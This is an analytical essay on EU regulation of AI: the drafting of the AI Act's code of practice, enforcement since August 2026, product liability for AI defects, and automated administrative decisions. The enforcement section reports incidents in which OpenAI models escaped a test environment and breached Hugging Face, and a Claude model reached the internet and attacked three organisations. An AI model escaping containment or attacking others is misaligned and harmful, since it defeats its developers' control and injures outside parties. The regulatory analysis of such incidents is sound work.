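Thirteen unpaid independent experts wrote the code as chairs and vice-chairs of the working groups. Most worked at institutions outside the EU, and only those responsible for copyright were lawyers. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting, but the chairs did not need their agreement, whereas the committees that write harmonised standards must reach consensus. In the second draft, the AI Office added a note suggesting that official guidelines might be a better place to explain systemic risk. Four months into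 the process, it was still unclear who should explain the code's central term, which supports Carey's account of the uncertainty.

Model providers had their own workshops with the chairs. Other participants could speak to the chairs live mainly in four large plenary sessions, where few got a turn. Peukert argues that this arrangement was justified because the duties bind only providers, who also know the technology best, and because the chairs could meet anyone else who asked. Goethe University's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert* includes OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, but also Getty Images, music publishers and copyright scholars. The list shows that one chair heard from several sides, but not whose arguments changed the text.

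In April 2025 a critic writing on Verfassungsblog objected that the drafting of the code had no structured rules, even though the code would probably influence how the Commission enforced the law. An EU regulation governs the drafting of harmonised standards, but only one vaguely worded article of the AI Act covered the drafting of the code.

Twenty-six companies signed the code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. Signing has a weaker legal effect than following a harmonised standard, because it creates no presumption of conformity. A signatory can use the code to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission still judges each case. A company that does not sign must show by other adequate means that it complies, and may receive more requests for information. The Commission may take a signatory's commitments into account when setting a fine.

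Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. The Act expressly allows providers of models without systemic risk to leave out the duties that do not concern them, but it does not mention accepting only the safety and security chapter, as xAI did. Since the Commission accepted xAI's choice, Peukert concludes that there are in practice three codes.

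He also finds that the process diffused responsibility. The chairs wrote the text, the companies decided whether to sign, and the Commission and the AI Board assessed the result. Nobody controlled all three steps, and there was no formal vote. In his view, the final text already reflected the limits each group had set, because otherwise the signatures and assessments could not have followed within three weeks. This makes it hard for a citizen who thinks a safety rule is too weak to tell who weakened it.

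Peukert's account partly corrects Carey's. Providers had privileged access, but independent experts drafted the code and sometimes adopted rules that many participants opposed. Responsibility most reasonably lies with the Commission, whose AI Office chose the chairs and ran the process. The AI Office could also have found the code inadequate, in which case the Commission could have written common rules itself.

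### Risks that appear in systems

A model cannot do anything until someone builds it into a system with an interface and, often, access to other software. The Act's duties on systemic risk apply to the model, while the system built on it is usually subject only to transparency duties, unless it falls into a high-risk category. Carey calls this a blind spot because the harm occurs in the system.

For example, a small company might build a news assistant on a powerful model and attract millions of users before an election. Summarising the news does not by itself make the assistant a high-risk system. The model's provider must consider harmful manipulation in general, but it may not know about the instructions that make this assistant favour one candidate.

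The gap is smaller than the term "blind spot" suggests. The model's provider must consider risks that can spread along the value chain, including through foreseeable uses by other companies. Carey's example is a model below the compute threshold that someone installs in critical infrastructure. The Act lists safety components of such infrastructure as high-risk, so the rules for high-risk systems would cover many of these cases once they apply in December 2027. The news assistant is a harder case because neither set of rules clearly requires anyone to examine the finished product for systemic risk.

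He recognises that the obvious remedy, imposing duties on every company that adapts a powerful model, could overwhelm small firms and scatter responsibility for risk management across many companies. One compromise would be to apply these duties only to systems with very many users, much as the Digital Services Act has special rules for very large platforms.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Soder and Prović predicted that the code's success would depend on political will and the capacity to enforce it (*From Code to Compliance*, 2025). The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). In extreme cases it can also withdraw or recall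 a model, a power its spokesman stressed in September (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

The AI Office does most of this work. The AI Board coordinates with the member states, the scientific panel supplies expertise, and an advisory forum represents commercial and non-commercial interests. The forum held only its second meeting in November 2026 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

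The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and reports from companies that build on the models. Those companies' reports could reveal some of the problems that appear only in finished systems. More than 30 providers received requests, according to the technology blog TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

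The most serious cases concern two incidents in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI Office found the documents both companies had volunteered insufficient and asked them for more information in October. According to Uuk, the Commission has asked how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU and how the companies have changed their safety practices.

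Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had only requested information and was still assessing the answers, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The Act may not apply to these incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether it covers models that escape during testing, since it exempts research activities. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal work properly. The code partly supports that argument, because it lists loss of control as a default risk and requires monitoring before and after release. But a voluntary code cannot extend the scope of the law, so the Commission would have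 to show that the Act itself covers the conduct. If it does not, a provider's duty to reduce the risk of losing control would begin only after some of the most dangerous experiments were over.

Enforcement also depends on facts that the companies know best. In an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises, civil society groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, point out that the strictest duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify those declarations independently, including the compute figures. A developer that reported 9 × 10^24 operations instead of 1.08 × 10^25 would escape the presumption unless someone outside the company could detect the difference.

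## Liability, official decisions and law outside the EU

The AI Act is meant to prevent harm, but it gives an injured person no right to compensation. Liability law determines who pays, and several of the journal's contributors have examined how well it works when an AI system causes the harm. Others have asked whether a public authority may leave a decision to a machine.

The journal took up liability in its 2016 special issue on machines. In *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Man and the Machine*, Burri and Wildhaber (2016) trace the issue to a conference at the University of St. Gallen in June 2015. The journal's contents page (European Journal of Risk Regulation, 2016) lists five articles, on company law, intellectual property, legal automation, self-driving vehicles and the politics of robot autonomy.

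### Who pays when a self-driving car crashes

In most European countries, the holder of a vehicle is liable for accidents whether or not anyone was at fault. Lohmann (2016) argued in *Liability Issues Concerning Self-Driving Vehicles* that this rule already suits self-driving cars. The holder is the person who uses the vehicle at their own expense, and the liability covers every danger of operating it, including a failure of the automatic system. An injured pedestrian can therefore claim from the holder's insurer without proving whether a person or the automatic system was driving.

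The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer under product liability law, which also applies regardless of fault. For example, if a software defect makes a car fail to recognise a cyclist at dusk and the insurer pays her €200,000, it can seek reimbursement from the manufacturer. Lohmann wanted manufacturers to bear the cost because they have the most control over safety, profit from the sales and can spread the cost through their prices. She acknowledged that their liability could grow even if self-driving cars had fewer accidents, since driver error would no longer explain most crashes. This might discourage companies from making such cars.

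Lohmann also considered Sweden's system, in which insurance compensates the victim without a finding of liability. Victims get their money easily, but the system may cost more and it weakens the manufacturer's incentive to prevent accidents.

Her preferred solution works because cars have identifiable holders who must carry insurance. Most other AI products have no such holder. A patient harmed by a diagnostic program, for example, usually cannot bring a claim against a strictly liable holder, so a claim against the manufacturer matters much more.

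Shawn Bayern's article in the same issue, *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, was about company law. A company can already own property, sign contracts and be sued. US law gives the founders of a limited liability company wide freedom to agree on how it will make decisions, and they might agree to tie those decisions to a program's output. The program could then act through the company without any new law on the legal status of machines. People harmed by the program could sue the company, but they could collect damages only if it had assets or insurance.

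### Defects that nobody could have discovered

Under the development risks defence, which matters for new technology, a producer escapes product liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time of sale did not allow anyone to discover the defect. If the car manufacturer succeeded with this defence, the insurer would bear the €200,000 itself. A successful defence might also leave the patient with nothing.

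*The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age* (Izquierdo Grau, 2024) traces the defence to the debate after the thalidomide scandal. A German company began selling the drug in 1957 without animal or human trials, and about 4,000 babies were born with malformations after their mothers took it during pregnancy. A 1976 draft directive would have made producers liable even for undiscoverable defects, but the European Parliament asked for an exception in 1979. As a compromise, the 1985 Product Liability Directive gave producers the defence but let each member state remove it. In 1997 the EU Court of Justice made the defence harder to use by ruling that producers are judged against the most advanced accessible knowledge, regardless of what they actually knew.

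Izquierdo Grau argues that the defence hardly fits AI products, for three reasons:

- Unpredictable behaviour is a known feature of AI, so a producer that sells it accepts that risk.
- Manufacturers keep control of their products after the sale through software updates, so they can go on finding and correcting defects.
- Manufacturers must watch for security flaws throughout a product's life and can consult a European database of vulnerabilities, so few flaws are truly undiscoverable.

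The argument about unpredictability is the weakest because it confuses a general danger with a particular defect. Every drug company knows that a new medicine may have unknown side effects, but the defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect that caused the injury. Izquierdo Grau also argues that a self-driving car's decisions are fairly predictable because they draw on data from the whole fleet. But even a large fleet may have little data on rare situations, where an undiscovered defect is most likely to appear.

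The argument about control is stronger. Suppose a manufacturer sells a car in January 2027 and continues to update its software. In June 2028 researchers publish a test that reveals a defect, and in September the defect causes an accident. The manufacturer can use the defence if only the date of sale counts, but not if the period of control counts too, because it could have found the defect in June and sent out an update. It could still use the defence for an accident in March 2028, before the test was published. Izquierdo Grau therefore goes too far in concluding that a manufacturer cannot rely on the defence while it controls the product.

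He would keep the defence for medicines and food. That choice is odd, because Spain removed the defence for those same products, and France and Germany made exceptions for blood products and pharmaceuticals. A better reason to treat software differently is that a manufacturer can fix it with an update after sale, even in a million cars, but cannot correct a medicine that someone has already taken.

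### The new directive and the abandoned one

Izquierdo Grau wrote about the Commission's 2022 proposal for a new Product Liability Directive and the Council's amendments. He understood the proposal to cover software only when it was part of a product or connected to one. The EU adopted the final version, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, in October 2024. It also covers stand-alone software, so the maker of a diagnostic program can be liable. The new directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones.

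The directive keeps the development risks defence but extends the relevant time to include the period when the product is under the manufacturer's control. Member states may remove the defence for particular types of product if this serves the public interest and is proportionate. One country could therefore deny the defence to makers of self-driving cars while another allowed it, the unequal treatment that Izquierdo Grau feared.

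Lohmann had noticed that victims struggle to prove a software defect in court, and the directive also addresses this difficulty. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant who shows that a defect is likely can benefit from a presumption that it exists, which the manufacturer must then disprove.

The directive covers injury, property damage and loss of data, but not discrimination alone. An applicant wrongly rejected by a biased hiring tool therefore cannot recover lost wages under the directive. The proposed AI Liability Directive might have helped by giving claimants access to evidence and making it easier to prove that someone's fault had led to a harmful AI output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so later that year. The applicant must rely on national liability law and on anti-discrimination law.

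The journal's 2019 special issue was about whether judges or legislators should adapt the law to new technology. In *Law in the Face of Disruptive Technology, An Introduction*, Kołacz and Quintavalla summarise an argument they made with Yalnazov that courts are better placed to deal with technologies whose risks are reasonably well understood, such as self-driving cars, while legislators should deal with those whose risks are uncertain, such as 3D printing. Their distinction depends on how much it costs judges and legislators to acquire information.

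Two other articles in that issue show why information matters. Heine and Li found that because businesses using 3D printing do not depend on large-scale production, less information about their products becomes available. Courts then struggle to identify who caused the harm. Buiten argued that transparency rules for AI should require explanations of possible bias that people can understand and producers can feasibly provide, so that judges can assess the risks. The new directive combines both approaches, since legislators wrote the presumptions and judges must decide when a case is complex enough to use them.

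### May an authority let a machine decide?

Besides paying compensation for its mistakes, a public authority must examine each case carefully and give reasons for its decision. These duties are especially important when the authority has administrative discretion, meaning that the law lets it choose between lawful decisions.

European countries differ on whether authorities may automate discretionary decisions. Germany's general administrative procedure law allows a fully automated decision only if a statute permits it and the authority has no discretion. Spanish law regulates automated decisions without mentioning discretion. Estonia considered allowing rule-based systems to exercise discretion, but shelved the draft for political reasons.

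Covilla (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion*, compares these laws and argues that a machine should be allowed to exercise discretion alone only if the choice is technical, depends on correlations and cannot harm a person's rights. For example, a health authority could let software choose which fruit vendors to inspect, because officials already make that choice from patterns, experience or a hunch. A person would still have to decide whether to fine a vendor or close the shop. Covilla would allow partly automated decisions more widely.

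He would also adapt the usual legal safeguards. Explaining the correlations could count as giving sufficient reasons for a choice that affects nobody's rights. A human should decide any appeal, and a judge should use a court-appointed expert to check how the authority developed and used the system. Judges should examine off-the-shelf software more strictly than a system built for the authority's own task.

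The vendor example could do more harm than Covilla suggests. If 10% of vendors in each of two districts broke the rules, and inspectors made 90 visits to the first district and 10 to the second, they would expect to record nine violations in the first and one in the second. A model trained only on these counts would keep sending inspectors to the first district, where vendors would receive more fines for the same conduct. Covilla separates the inspection from the fine, but a biased choice of whom to inspect also makes the fines unfair.

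*Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration*, a preprint from outside the journal, raises the broader objection that tools relying on statistical regularities can obscure who is responsible and mishandle atypical cases. Officials have discretion partly because legislators cannot foresee all such cases.

In *The AI Act from the Perspective of Administrative Law*, part of the 2025 special issue of the European Journal of Risk Regulation, Mir (2024) writes that the Act may at first disappoint administrative lawyers because it treats AI mainly as a product, has no chapter on public authorities and imposes its strictest duties on few systems. But he considers it a real advance, because most of the sensitive uses in Annex III concern public authorities and affect people's basic living conditions.

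An authority that commissions a system becomes its provider, so it cannot leave the provider's duties to a contractor. An authority that uses a high-risk system must assess its effect on fundamental rights, register its use and assign competent staff to oversee it. Mir especially welcomes the Act's coverage of systems that only influence a human decision, because people tend to rely too much on a computer's suggestion (automation bias). Member states may also add safeguards, for example by forbidding their own authorities to automate certain discretionary decisions.

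Mir is more optimistic about Article 86, which gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to "obtain" an explanation. He infers from that verb that authorities must provide one even if nobody asks. The EU's data protection law uses the same verb for the right of access to personal data, which people exercise by making a request, so the wording alone does not prove his point. He also expects the article to limit the use of opaque models. But an authority could perhaps describe a model's role and the main elements of a decision without explaining how the model works internally.

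Language models complicate this further because they can draft a whole decision, including the reasons. Another article in the special issue gives the example of building permits, where a model reads the application and drafts the decision, and an official checks, changes or rejects the draft. It argues that a draft issued without meaningful human involvement cannot fulfil the duty to give reasons, because the stated reasons do not show what led the model to its result. But an official who examines the draft properly can adopt its reasons as their own, and the model's internal workings then matter no more than those of any other drafting aid.

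This works well when the law allows only one correct answer. Discretionary decisions are harder, because both granting and refusing a permit may be lawful. An official who checks only for legal errors would approve whichever decision the model had drafted, so the model would in effect have made the choice.

### A benefit claim

In a hypothetical case, the law grants housing support to people below an income limit and allows an authority to accept a late claim "in cases of hardship". A woman applies six weeks late because she was in hospital. A model recommends refusal because late claims have rarely succeeded, and it drafts a letter. An official has ten minutes to decide.

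Covilla's approach rules out full automation because refusal would harm the woman's rights. Software could compare her income with the limit, but a person must decide whether her hospital stay amounts to hardship. His test gives a sensible answer, but it does not ensure that the official uses the ten minutes to consider her hospital stay.

Under the AI Act, the system would normally be high-risk because it evaluates eligibility for a public benefit and influences the outcome. Once the high-risk rules apply, the authority must tell the woman that it uses the system. A useful explanation would also include the fact that the model gave weight to the delay, and why the official accepted or rejected her reason for it. The Act also makes the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and the general principles of EU law relevant, as a post on Verfassungsblog (2025) notes. The Charter includes a duty to give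 reasons, but addresses it to the EU's own administration.

Data protection law also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In the *Schufa* case (2023), the EU Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, the model's recommendation could legally be the decision if officials almost always follow it, even when an official signs the decision.

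The authority therefore needs evidence that its officials actually examine the drafts. The article on language models mentions countering automation bias by putting deliberate errors into some outputs and warning officials that this happens. The same method could measure oversight. If the model is wrong in 5 of every 100 claims and an official catches 12 of 20 planted errors, at that rate she would miss two of the five real errors. The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones, and the authority must remove them before any letter goes out.

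A simpler safeguard is for the official to record her own view on hardship before she sees the recommendation. This reduces the time saved by automation, but it keeps the choice with her. The authority could still save time on the income calculation and the wording of the letter.

### AI law outside the EU

The three special issues contain little on AI law outside the EU. Apart from Bayern's article, the most substantial comparison is Covilla's short account of the United States. He relied on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which allowed federal agencies to use AI subject to assessment and monitoring and encouraged them to leave some discretion to expert staff in benefit programmes. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so this part of the comparison is out of date.

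Covilla also describes "hard look" review, in which US courts check whether an agency considered the relevant matters when it used its discretion, rather than substituting their own choice. A US agency that ignored a hospital stay when applying a hardship rule might lose in court for that reason, whether a person or a model had overlooked it. Covilla understates the effect of *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) when he writes that the Supreme Court limited deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. The Court overruled the doctrine that required such deference, though judges still defer to agencies' findings of fact and policy choices.

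Ebers doubts that legislators outside the EU will copy the AI Act, although many EU politicians expect a "Brussels effect", in which foreign companies or legislators adopt EU rules. AI raises many loosely connected problems, and countries disagree about which of them to regulate. Even governments that all endorse "fairness" may disagree about facial recognition. The Act also depends on EU laws on product safety, data protection and discrimination, so it would make little sense on its own.

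Lohmann's article provides a contrasting example from Switzerland, which is not an EU member but implemented the 1985 directive through its Product Liability Act. That directive dealt with one problem and needed few other laws to work, which supports Ebers's point about the AI Act. But a country does not have to copy the whole Act. For example, it could require hiring companies to test their tools for errors by group without adopting the EU's system of standards and conformity assessment.

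Ebers also thinks copying the Act would be unwise. Nobody yet knows its economic and social effects, and any mistakes in it would spread to other countries. The EU has no general power to harmonise the protection of fundamental rights, so it based the Act largely on its power to regulate the internal market and used the methods of product safety law. A country without that constraint could give the rejected job applicant a direct claim against the employer or the provider.

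He adds that different national laws allow experimentation, since countries can learn from one another's successes and failures. This works only if they collect comparable evidence. If one country required approval before a hiring tool went on sale and another relied on lawsuits afterwards, both would need to record how many qualified applicants the tools rejected.
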